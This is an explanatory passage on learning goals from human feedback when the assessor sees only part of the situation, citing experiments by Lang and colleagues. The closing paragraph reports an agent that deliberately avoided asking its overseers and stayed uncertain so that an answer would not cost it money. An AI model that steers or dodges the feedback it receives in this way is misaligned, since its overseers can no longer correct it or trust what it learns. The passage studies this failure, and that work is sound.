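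If the assessor can't see more, the learner can model what the assessor saw. Lang and colleagues tried this in four simulated versions of the software task where an ordinary learner had chosen badly. The learner that knew what the user could see, and what the user would believe about the rest, found the best policy in three of them. Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three successes to luck, because the comparisons had not settled which policy was best. In real settings, somebody would have to work out what each user believes about the parts they can't see. Lang and colleagues prove that small errors in this model cause only small errors in the inferred returns, provided that a perfect model would leave no ambiguity about those returns.

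The learner can also stay uncertain about the goal and ask before it does anything unusual, such as leaving the kettle on all day. This is sensible, but uncertainty alone doesn't prevent manipulation. It makes a learner ask honest questions only if the learner can't gain by choosing which answer it hears. The agent that avoided both parents was uncertain about its goal, and it deliberately stayed uncertain because an answer would have cost it the money.
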